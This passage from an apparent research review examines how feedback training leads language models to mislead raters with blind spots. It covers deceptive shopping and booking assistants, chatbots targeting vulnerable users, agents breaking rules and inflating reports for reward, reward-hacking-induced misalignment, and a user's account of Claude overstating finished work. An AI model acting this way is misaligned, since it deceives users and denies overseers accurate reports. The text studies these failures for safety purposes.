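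The filter, GPT-4o-mini, had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It detected false claims but often missed the gentler steering, which therefore stayed in the training data and continued to earn good ratings. The model had already used some of this steering without a filter, so filtering removed only the tactic that the filter could detect. This is close to the worry about blind spots, except that the model changed its tactics with everyone instead of behaving differently in two situations.

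The filter failed in another way in therapy talk and on political questions. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. The LessWrong post suggests that the model extrapolated from borderline cases. If users consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies, the ratings that remain after filtering still favour harm, and training on them may make the model more harmful than any example left in its data.

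An audience member at Carroll's talk suggested identifying gameable users and excluding their ratings from training. This might work in the therapy-talk setting, since the developer may be able to detect the same cue the model uses to identify these users. It would not help in the booking-assistance setting, where excluding everyone who can be fooled would leave no ratings to train on.

### How far simulated users can stand in for real ones

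Language models played all the users in these experiments and produced all the ratings, following instructions about what to like. Real users are less consistent. Outside the simulations, booking tools don't always fail, and harmful choices don't always turn out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings. They argue that their results matter as long as some small fraction of real users rate replies this way. Testing that would mean repeatedly releasing a potentially harmful chatbot to vulnerable people, which would be expensive and hard to justify.

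They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues, whose programming half still offers some support.

A more basic problem with using this experiment to study blind spots is that the gameable therapy users were not really fooled when they gave their ratings. They wanted approval and received it. The notes called them gullible, but the researchers observe that these users consistently gave good ratings only to replies that validated what they were leaning towards. Their ratings were a poor guide to their interests, but better evidence or more time to check the replies would not have changed those ratings.

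No environment showed a model deceiving only the users who couldn't check its claims. The booking model deceived users who couldn't check, but it had no users who could. The therapy model treated two groups of users differently, but the groups differed in what they wanted. A modified booking environment could test for selective deception by showing the error message to half of the users and giving the model some way to tell which half. If the model then lied only to the other half, its behaviour would depend on what users could see.

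### Could task difficulty be the cue?

Even a realistic version of the therapy result would not carry over directly to paid raters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tactics that work on annotators on average, not ones tailored to one person's weaknesses. The main exception is when an annotator talks with the model before rating it, because the conversation may reveal something about that person.

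A model doesn't need information about the rater, however, if most raters have trouble with the same kinds of task, because the task is in the prompt. Carroll similarly argues that developers can't hide universal weaknesses from the model, because it learns about them from the feedback. If raters usually catch errors in short calculations but miss them in long legal arguments, the ratings will contain that pattern even if no one describes it to the model. The experiment with favourite colours suggests that a cue needs no obvious connection to the weakness, so length or subject matter might be enough.

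The effect may be weaker when the cue is a task's difficulty. In therapy talk, the cue separated users who rewarded opposite replies. Difficulty separates tasks much less cleanly, because raters catch some errors in hard work and miss some in easy work. Even on the hardest misconceptions tested by Sharma and colleagues, the reward model scored the truthful answer higher slightly more often than it did the sycophantic one, so a model that misled on all of them would lose reward on average. To gain reward by misleading, it would need a finer cue, such as one that identified the particular false claims raters believe.

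If a model misled users only on hard tasks, this would also be harder to recognise, because its misleading answers could be put down to a lack of skill. The therapy model's harmful advice to one version of Mateo can't be explained that way, since the model could give good advice to either version.

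## Experiments that change what the rater knows about the outcome

The two groups of users in the therapy experiment wanted different things from the chatbot. To isolate the effect of a blind spot, an experiment has to keep the raters' wishes the same and change only what they know. Liang and colleagues did this with the shopping assistant described earlier, training some versions on customers' judgments straight after the conversation and others on judgments made after customers found out what they had bought. Training on the immediate judgments produced assistants that pleased customers but sold them the wrong products, while training on the later judgments produced far more honest ones. This is probably the most direct evidence that a rater's blind spot can cause a model to learn to mislead. However, the models were small and older, and the customers in training were language models.

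### A shop where only the assistant knows the products

Each customer chooses among three products and needs one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see a list of eight features for each product, but the customer can't. Sometimes the list leaves out a feature, and then the assistant doesn't know about it either.

Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B served as the assistants, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. The customer talked to the assistant and decided which product to buy, if any. To produce training data, it did this in two shops and chose the one whose service it rated more satisfactory. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant and tested the trained assistants on 1,200 scenarios.

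The researchers measured the result by true utility and by satisfaction. True utility depends only on the purchase. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 for a product without the required feature and 1 for a product with it. When the customer also cares about price, a suitable product instead scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Satisfaction is the customer's rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

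The instructions for that rating reserved a 5 for clear and accurate information and a 1 for misleading or incorrect information. So these customers gave the misleading assistant high ratings because they believed it, and unlike the gameable therapy users, they did not want what it gave them.

### Judging the assistant before and after the purchase

The experiment had three feedback conditions. With immediate feedback, customers judged the assistant straight after the conversation. With partial hindsight, they first learned what the product they had bought was really like. With oracle hindsight, they received all the information, including the features of the products they had not bought.

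The results below are for Llama-2-7B. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) and SimPO learn directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training method | Satisfaction, immediate feedback | True utility, immediate feedback | Satisfaction, partial hindsight | True utility, partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
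| PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| SimPO | 0.94 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 out of 5. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought a product without the feature they needed. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell. The damage was greatest with PPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new responses during training and so has more chances to find ones that customers overrate.

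Partial hindsight made utility positive with all three methods. Satisfaction was lower, which is unsurprising because the honest answer is often disappointing. In the television example, the assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that none of the three had 8K resolution, and the customer left without buying anything.

Oracle hindsight helped only slightly more. Liang and colleagues found that with PPO it raised utility to 0.24 and also aligned satisfaction with utility. They take the small difference between partial and oracle hindsight as a sign that the main problem is people's poor predictions of consequences, not the partial view that Lang and colleagues studied. But the customers predicted badly because they couldn't see the features, and partial hindsight revealed the most important ones, those of the product they had bought. The small difference shows only that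 information about the other two products added little.

The design avoids a weakness of the repaired question-answering experiment, which gave both the model and the reward model access to the full story. Here the assistant had the same kind of product list in every condition, and only the customer's information changed. That change also affected scores on a general test of truthfulness.

### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

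Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome of a purchase, because waiting to see how real purchases turn out would be slow and letting an assistant mislead customers in the meantime would be hard to defend. A model predicts what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the conversation.

An outside observer might expect a simulator's mistakes to create a new blind spot. The argument that they needn't do so depends on where the mistakes come from. Let s stand for the possible facts about the products, and U for the utility of a purchase given those facts. The two kinds of feedback then reflect

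immediate value = Σ b(s | conversation) · U(s, purchase)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | simulator's information) · U(s, purchase)

Here b is the customer's belief and P is the simulator's. The assistant can raise the immediate value by changing b, for instance by claiming that a television is 8K. It can't change P if the developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Its claims can then still affect the purchase, but not how good the purchase appears.

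Suppose that no television in the shop is 8K, and that buying a television is worth 1 to the customer if it is 8K and −1 if it is not. If the assistant claims that one is 8K and the customer is 90% sure that this is true, the customer expects a utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a utility of 0, so immediate feedback favours the false claim. Now suppose that the customer sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback, and that the simulator wrongly shows an 8K picture with probability e. The average value of the false claim is then e − (1 − e) = 2e − 1. Even if the simulator is wrong 30% of the time, the false claim averages −0.4, so feedback favours the honest answer.

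Honesty stops being the better strategy once e passes 50%, so the simulator must be reasonably accurate as well as independent of the conversation. Independence also gives less protection against systematic errors. If a simulator always assumed that televisions with an unlisted resolution were 8K, training could teach the assistant to steer customers towards those televisions. The assistant couldn't cause the error but could still exploit it, much as models learned to exploit the checker that accepted any answer containing "python".

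The researchers used only simulated outcomes in training, but people who later tried one of the resulting assistants still made better purchases than those who tried an assistant trained on immediate feedback. However, a shop is fairly easy to simulate because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Predicting the consequences of medical or legal advice would be much harder.

### Two ratings from the same customer

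The researchers also tested DPO-trained Llama-3-8B assistants on 200 people. Participants chose what to ask about, read the assistant's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and then rated the assistant. Those who had bought something learned whether it had the required feature, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers decided whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

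| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with partial hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected feedback only at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. Individual first ratings correlated significantly with how well the purchase turned out for the honest assistant, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Training on immediate feedback thus seems to have made that feedback a worse measure of the outcome.

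People also penalized honesty less than the simulated customers, whose satisfaction fell considerably with partial hindsight. The simulated customers may be easier to fool or flatter than people. They mostly gave a perfect 5 to the Llama-2-7B assistant trained on immediate feedback, while people gave its Llama-3-8B counterpart an average of 3.74. The models differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

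Preference training uses choices between responses, not average ratings, so it matters more whether the simulated customer makes the same choices as people. The researchers checked this on ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its purchase decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a simulated customer that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

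The main human study has a similar weakness. Its 200 participants saw prepared replies to only ten scenarios in total. The assistant trained on immediate feedback gave false information in 80% of the scenarios, and the other assistant gave none. That is a large difference, but it comes from a small sample. The study is strong evidence that those replies misled people, but weaker evidence of how often either assistant would mislead people in general.

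### When the assistant doesn't know either

Most of the same researchers then studied how the assistant's claims depended on the information it had. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers ran 3,600 variations of the shopping scenarios on the assistants that had learned from immediate feedback. In each one, they changed only the entry in the assistant's list for the required feature of the cheapest of the three products, marking the feature as present, absent or unspecified. An AI judge then classified what the assistant told the customer.

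With Llama-3-8B, training raised the share of responses claiming that the feature was present from 20.9% to 84.5% when the list left it unspecified, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was listed as absent. When the feature was present, correct claims also rose, from 87.5% to 97.8%. The assistant had become more likely to claim the feature in all three cases, although its answers to separate questions suggested that it hadn't become confused about the facts.

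Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases deception more when the truth is unknown. That conclusion depends on how one measures the increase. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds of claiming the feature after training with the odds before.

| Assistant and what its list said | Claimed the feature, before → after | Increase in percentage points | Simple ratio | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
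| Llama-3-8B, unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 63.6 | 4.0 | 21 |
| Llama-3-8B, absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 56.1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| Llama-2-7B, unspecified | 22.3% → 79.1% | 56.8 | 3.5 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B, absent | 18.8% → 70.9% | 52.1 | 3.8 | 11 |

The increase is larger for unspecified features when measured in percentage points or odds ratios, but larger for absent features when measured as a simple ratio. The simple ratio is a poor measure here because a rate can't exceed 100%, so one that starts at 20.9% can grow at most 4.8-fold, while one that starts at 11.8% can grow up to 8.5-fold. The significance test used odds, and training also multiplies the odds in the formula given earlier.

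Even in odds, the difference seems to come mostly from what the assistant used to say instead. The published figures separate denials that the feature existed from answers that left its status uncertain. For Llama-3-8B, the odds of claiming the feature rather than leaving it uncertain rose by a factor of about 26 when the list left it unspecified and 24 when the list said it was absent. The odds of claiming it rather than denying it rose by a factor of about 12 when it was unspecified and 14 when it was absent. The two situations therefore look almost the same when the same pair of answers is compared. The overall odds ratio is higher for unspecified features because the assistant had mostly given uncertain answers about them, and training suppressed uncertain answers more strongly than denials. In Llama-2-7B, both factors were larger when the feature was absent (about 27 and 7) than when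 it was unspecified (about 20 and 6), which is the opposite of the researchers' conclusion.

We would expect this near-equality if customers' blind spots were driving the change. "Unknown" refers to what the assistant knew. The customer could see only the price in either case, so a false claim about an absent feature was just as hard to check as a guess about an unspecified one, and immediate feedback rewarded both equally. But the contrast can't test whether blind spots cause misleading, because what the customer could see never changed. The experiment on the timing of feedback can test this because it changed what the customer could see.

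A claim about an unspecified feature is unsupported but might be true, whereas a claim about an absent feature contradicts information in the assistant's prompt, so it is much harder to excuse as a guess.

Some of the misleading responses contained no false claim. Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which became 57.8% more common in the shop after training. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one. After training, it recommended a cheaper cleaner whose filter type was unspecified, said the cleaner "may meet your requirement" and pointed out that a corded cleaner can't run out of battery.

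Responses with paltering also became more harmful. Holding three other kinds of empty or unsupported talk fixed, paltering was associated with a utility 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. These figures are less reliable than those for plain claims, since people often disagreed about what counted as paltering, and the AI judge matched their majority view in only 70% of the cases tested. But paltering could undermine efforts to fix the problem by checking individual statements, because each statement may pass.

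### Prices that only the assistant could see

In some scenarios, customers could see the products' prices, and in others only the assistant could. Liang and colleagues varied this to study how limiting what customers observe affects their feedback and the assistant's behaviour, but they don't report separate results for visible and hidden prices.

One failure they describe suggests that the comparison is worth making. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Two of the three dishwashers had adjustable racks, at $950 and $770. An assistant trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one and called it the only option that met the requirement, so the customer bought it. The true utility of that purchase was 770/950, or about 0.81, but a rater with partial hindsight would learn only that the racks were adjustable, as promised, and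 not that a cheaper model also had them. The researchers acknowledge that partial hindsight may therefore still reward an assistant for hiding or misstating prices.

A single example can't show that the hidden price caused the omission. A test could keep the shop and the customer's wishes the same and compare how often the same assistant leaves out a cheaper suitable product when prices are visible and when they are hidden. The assistant could tell the two cases apart because its prompt lists hidden prices under a note that customers can't see them. If it left out cheaper products mainly when prices were hidden, its honesty would depend on what the customer could see. That would be closer to a context partition than anything in the published results.

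A stronger test would mix the timing of feedback. Customers could rate the assistant after delivery if they bought a television, but before delivery if they bought a dishwasher. An assistant could then get the best ratings by being honest about televisions and misleading about dishwashers, and it could use the type of product to decide which to do. In the published experiments, each assistant learned from feedback with only one kind of timing, so they don't show whether an assistant would stay honest about televisions while learning to mislead about dishwashers.

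## Whether misleading stays in unchecked contexts or spreads

Misleading stays confined to unchecked work only if it doesn't spread to checked work and honesty doesn't spread from checked work to unchecked work. In studies so far, habits seem to spread easily to tasks that training leaves out, but they can stay separate when training rewards opposite behaviour in situations the model can distinguish. No experiment described here combined a real blind spot on some tasks with good checks on others, so this pattern is inferred from studies that each cover only part of the question.

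### What shopping conversations changed elsewhere

The shopping assistants show what can happen on tasks that training leaves out. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations, then tested them on public benchmarks unrelated to shopping. One, HaluEval, has the model judge whether an answer contains invented material, and another, TrustLLM, covers several aspects of trustworthiness.

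| Measure | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, avoiding invented content (average) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusing to reveal private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

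Immediate feedback worsened all six results, while hindsight feedback improved them all. Hindsight feedback also did better on TruthfulQA, a benchmark in which the model picks the true answer from a pair.

Good and bad habits therefore both spread, but which spread further depends on the benchmark. On HaluEval, immediate feedback lowered scores by an average of 5 points and hindsight feedback raised them by about 2. On TrustLLM's tests for invented content, immediate feedback lowered scores by 1 point and hindsight feedback raised them by 6. Liang and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and some of the differences are small enough to be noise.

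It is also unclear what spread. HaluEval tests whether a model recognises invented material, not whether it invents any. The assistant trained on immediate feedback scored 0.50 on question answering, which is what a model that approved every answer would score if half the answers in the test were invented. That assistant had learned to tell customers that products had the features they wanted, so it may have learned to say yes in general. The privacy scores also fit this explanation, since refusing to reveal an email address has little to do with truthfulness. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback had been rewarded for telling customers that no product suited them, which perhaps made it more willing to say no in general.

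Either way, the results are evidence against the idea that a habit stays in the context where it was trained. But they are weak evidence about whether misleading could remain confined to unchecked contexts, because nothing in this training opposed the spread. A developer who also trained the assistant on well-checked questions would penalise false answers to those questions while immediate feedback rewarded false answers in the shop.

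### An equation for side effects

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe side effects of training with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. A trait here is any property of a response that one can score. Let s be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the response itself, the equation is

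change in the trait's share = Cov(ω, s) = average of ω·s − (average of ω) × (average of s)

with all averages taken over the model's responses before the update. The average of ω·s is simply the trait's new share, and the average of ω is always 1, because probabilities must still add up to 1 after the update. A trait therefore becomes more common if the responses that have it tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait is the reason they gain it. (The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the response stays the same, such as the activity of some feature inside the model.)

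In a hypothetical example, raters can check the work behind half of a model's reports but not the other half, and 20% of the reports in each half are misleading.

| Kind of report | Share before | ω | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked, misleading | 10% | 1.4 | 14% |
| Unchecked, honest | 40% | 0.9 | 36% |
| Checked, misleading | 10% | 0.6 | 6% |
| Checked, honest | 40% | 1.1 | 44% |

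Across all the reports, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, so the share of misleading reports stays at 20%. Within the unchecked half, the covariance is 0.28 − 0.20 = +0.08, so the share rises to 28%. Within the checked half, it is 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08, so the share falls to 12%. One update therefore opens a 16-point gap between the halves, which an overall honesty score would not show.

For the partition to keep widening, the covariance has to stay positive on unchecked work and negative on checked work. This may not happen in a real network, because an update on unchecked reports also changes the probabilities of checked ones. If such an update raises ω for misleading reports on checked work from 0.6 to above 1, misleading has spread to checked work.

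The equation can't predict whether that will happen. It is true by definition, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as a way to account for changes between two versions of a model, not to forecast later versions. Applying it to unchecked work also requires someone to judge which reports are misleading, which the raters there can't do.

### Following hints that are usually right

Soubki and colleagues say a trait "hitchhikes" when training makes it more or less common even though the reward does not target it. They first demonstrated this in a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Each response had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward. Some responses also had a trait that was correlated with quality but did not itself affect reward. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low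 quality. This happened even though the policy stored separate probabilities for each prompt, so hitchhiking does not require learning to spread from one prompt to another.

Their experiment with a language model bears more directly on whether misleading spreads. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each prompt also included a hint, an answer that another person had suggested. The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints, changing the hint to see whether the answer changed with it.

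Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Those trained with no hints, or with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, were hardly affected. The Price equation closely accounted for the changes.

This reward had no blind spot. In the 50% run, training penalized the model every time it followed a wrong hint, and wrong hints made up half of the total, yet the habit took over anyway. The likely reason is that the model couldn't tell wrong hints from right ones. The arithmetic was probably hard for so small a model, which had to answer with a single letter. With four options, guessing earns a reward 25% of the time, while following a hint that is right half the time earns one 50% of the time. (In that sense, the habit did help the model earn reward, so it is a less pure case of hitchhiking than the toy policy's trait.)

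The result matches the earlier calculation, in which the model tends to learn the same habit for all tasks that look alike to it, the one that earns more reward on average.

### Forecasting what will spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* offers a formula that does make forecasts. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes the log-weight of a behaviour, roughly the logarithm of how strongly the model favours it, by

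Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those responses score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The developers estimated the constant from one run and used the formula to forecast how often their model would misbehave later in training. They found that the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its later behaviour, but could change dramatically. Forecasts improved when they also accounted for how strongly the reward favoured each behaviour.

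If the formula holds, misleading may not stay entirely in unchecked work. With the same Ā, a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses gets only a tenth of the push that one appearing in 10% gets. The pressure against misleading on checked work therefore weakens as it becomes rare there, while training may still strongly reward it on unchecked work. Any spread from unchecked to checked work would then leave some misleading where a developer could notice it. However, the published forecasts are for misbehaviour that a grader detected, so they don't show that the formula works for misbehaviour that a grader misses.

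Forecasting how one habit affects another is much harder. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, LessWrong, 2026) reports on a project that fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. In a contest to predict the results, the best entry's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects, or 0.28 if its blanks count as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was 0.85. The project used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning, but the contest suggests that nobody should be very confident about which side effects a given reward will have.

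### Opposite rewards, and a buffer from earlier training

Misleading behaviour is easiest to see staying in one context when training rewards opposite behaviour in two situations, as in the therapy experiment where a model learned to target 2% of users. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended that work to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users in each environment were gameable. An AI judge scored replies for harmfulness or sycophancy, and the researchers measured how much higher the scores were for gameable users.

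They trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training was on-policy, meaning the model learned only from its own responses.

Larger models targeted gameable users less than smaller models did in therapy conversations, but more when users asked a general chatbot for advice or discussed politics. The rank correlation between a model's size and its largest gap between gameable and other users was −0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics.

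To find out why, the researchers changed the advice environment step by step until it resembled therapy. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. The correlation came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also added notes describing vulnerable users and removed the differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to become more careful when a prompt states that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle cues such as a validation-seeking tone.

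The second finding probably matters more for blind spots, because real prompts rarely include an explicit sign that the rater can't check the answer. If larger models are better at using subtle cues, partitions could become sharper as models improve. But the largest model in this study had only 14 billion parameters, and the users again differed in their preferences rather than in their ability to check answers.

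The study also found evidence that good behaviour can spread into situations that reward bad behaviour. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training targeted gameable therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size targeted them little or not at all. Eshuijs and colleagues call this protection a safety buffer. Their training sampled only five responses per prompt, so if a model almost never writes a harmful reply, there is nothing harmful to reinforce. Williams and colleagues' method was more likely to pick up a rare harmful reply because it selected the ten best-rated conversations out of 160.

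The buffer may only delay the problem. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no difference between the two groups at the start. The 4-billion model began targeting gameable users halfway through training and ended up with a larger gap than the two smallest Qwen models. Each run lasted 300 steps, so some of the models that stayed safe might also have started doing so with more training. The correlations use the largest gap at any point in training, so a high value doesn't mean the gap lasted.

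A model could also please gameable users without encouraging harm, because replies that asked the user a question tended to earn better ratings in both therapy and advice. A rater with a blind spot may similarly reward a harmless alternative, such as a clear and useful account of what went wrong. Earlier training in honesty would be more likely to last on tasks where such an account is rated nearly as highly as a false claim of success.

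### Shortcuts and rules in agents' work

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied agents that complete multi-step jobs with software tools. Each prompt stated a rule, such as a limit on requests to an outside service. In "conflict" tasks, the agent could finish the job within the rule but would get a higher reward by breaking it. The reward depended only on the result, with no check on whether the agent had followed the rule.

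Training on this reward taught Qwen3.5-4B to break the rules. In one task, it did more real work by exceeding its allowance. In another, it had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, and its reported score approached the maximum while the actual repairs got worse. The second case is misleading in the sense used here, but the first need not deceive anyone about how much work was done.

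Even when conflict tasks made up only 25% of the training mixture, the agent committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on the outside-service task after 128 updates. Shen can turn a conflict task into an ordinary one by raising the agent's allowance, which makes the same heavy use legitimate. Ordinary tasks made this way never reward restraint, so the agent may have learned no good habit from the other 75% to carry over. The result therefore may not show that good behaviour fails to spread. A mixture in which most tasks penalized violations would test this better.

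Shen ran a different test by adding a penalty of 1 whenever the record of a job contained a violation. In theory, such a penalty makes obeying the rules the best strategy if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking them:

λ > V_s* − V_c*

Here λ is the penalty, V_s* is the highest value an agent can get by breaking the rules, and V_c* is the highest it can get by following them.

Agents trained with this penalty on tasks with resource limits also behaved better on tasks with a different kind of rule. On 32 new tasks in which the required evidence changed during the work, they finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for agents trained without the penalty. Both groups did all of the real work. The agents trained with the penalty also adapted when a task gave them wider permission, so they seem to have learned more than just to avoid a particular action.

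OpenAI reports that good behaviour spreads similarly. Reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness led to gains beyond the training domains, and these gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

These results are encouraging for honesty on unchecked work, but they have the same gap as the benchmark scores of the shopping assistants. Shen's new tasks tested the agents without further training, so the agents got no reward for breaking the new rules. Resisting adversarial prompts is also different from resisting thousands of updates that reward misleading. Shen also found that the penalty only partly removed violations that an agent had already learned, so a check added late may leave some of the misleading in place.

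### Safety training that covered only chat

A model can also end up misaligned in only some contexts because its developers corrected it in the others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which used environments from the company's production training. As Eshuijs and colleagues summarise it, learning to hack the reward in those environments led to broader misalignment in safety evaluations and in realistic agentic tasks, where a model carries out multi-step work with tools. Safety training on chat-style prompts then restored good behaviour in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks.

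The study is therefore evidence of both spread and containment. Bad behaviour spread from the tasks where it had been rewarded to others where it had not. The effect of safety training did not spread as far, so the model behaved well in the kind of conversation that training covered and badly elsewhere. A developer who looked only at chat would have been falsely reassured, like the developer in the earlier calculation who tested only easily checked tasks.

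But the cause was uneven coverage of safety training, which didn't require any rater to make a mistake. More varied safety training was one of the mitigations that worked, because it extended the correction to situations the chat prompts had missed. It would help much less where raters have a blind spot. If they can't recognise a false report of an agent's work, collecting more of their ratings on such reports would reward the false ones again.

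Inoculation prompting was another successful mitigation. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting. The model is then less likely to associate the exploit with misconduct, so learning it is less likely to make the model behave badly in general. This limits the spread but doesn't fix the faulty reward. When the fault is a rater's blind spot, limiting the spread could also have a drawback, because misleading is easier to discover if it spreads to checked work.

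The study also shows that a partition can persist despite a substantial attempt to remove it. The boundary here was between chat and agentic work, which any model can tell apart from the prompt. The difference between work that is hard to check and work that is easy to check may be less visible. But if raters find long agentic work harder to check than short answers, a boundary based on format could still become one based on how easily work can be checked.

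### What more varied training would favour

Developers now train one model on many kinds of task, which may affect which kind of partition can last. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

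Suppose a developer splits 10,000 updates evenly among the training environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced by 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it is reinforced by 10. A strategy that works in every environment is reinforced by all 10,000 in both cases, so its advantage should grow as training becomes more varied.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if such reasoning is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires increasing the variety by about the same factor.

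A model is less likely to learn to mislead in blind spots through many local tricks, because it would get little practice at each if it had to learn separate ways of fooling raters about legal arguments, code and medical summaries. Consistent honesty works across tasks, and the model might learn it if most of the training is well checked, but it loses reward wherever misleading work would score higher. Giving graders whatever they will accept also works across tasks and avoids that loss. This strategy produces honest work where graders would catch a false claim and misleading work where they wouldn't, and it would extend that split to new tasks without separate training on each.

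Good behaviour on checked tasks doesn't show whether a model would behave well on unchecked ones. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees it could cheat on a programming task, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the task properly. Meinke calls this reward-seeking without reward hacking. The same reasoning would favour cheating if the model thought the grader would miss it.

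It is uncertain how far the prediction applies to real training. It assumes fixed computing power, but developers often increase computing power and variety together, which could give local tricks enough practice after all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will develop such motivations, particularly if developers use techniques such as inoculation prompting.

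The order of training and the design of the network may matter too. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers training that switches between objectives, as modern training often does. It argues that the outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to reuse the same internal machinery for all of them. Training could produce a single general policy, a policy that behaves differently in each environment, or strategies that keep replacing one another. If strategies keep replacing one another, a model could mislead on unchecked work for part of its training and later stop, so a difference between its checked and unchecked work found halfway through training may be gone by the end.

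## Observations of deployed models on easy and hard-to-check work

If varied training favours giving graders whatever they will accept, we would expect deployed models to work honestly where someone would catch a false claim and to exaggerate their work elsewhere. One expert user has described a similar pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, and larger studies have since found that AI agents often report work they did not do. The cause is uncertain because tasks that are hard to check are usually also hard to do.

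### One expert's experience with Claude

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He reported that the models often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside routine software engineering, or hard to check with a program. The models were most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where a user could not immediately see whether they had done them.

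In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to run asynchronously, so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruption points and ran no tests of the new code. The existing tests passed, but only because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

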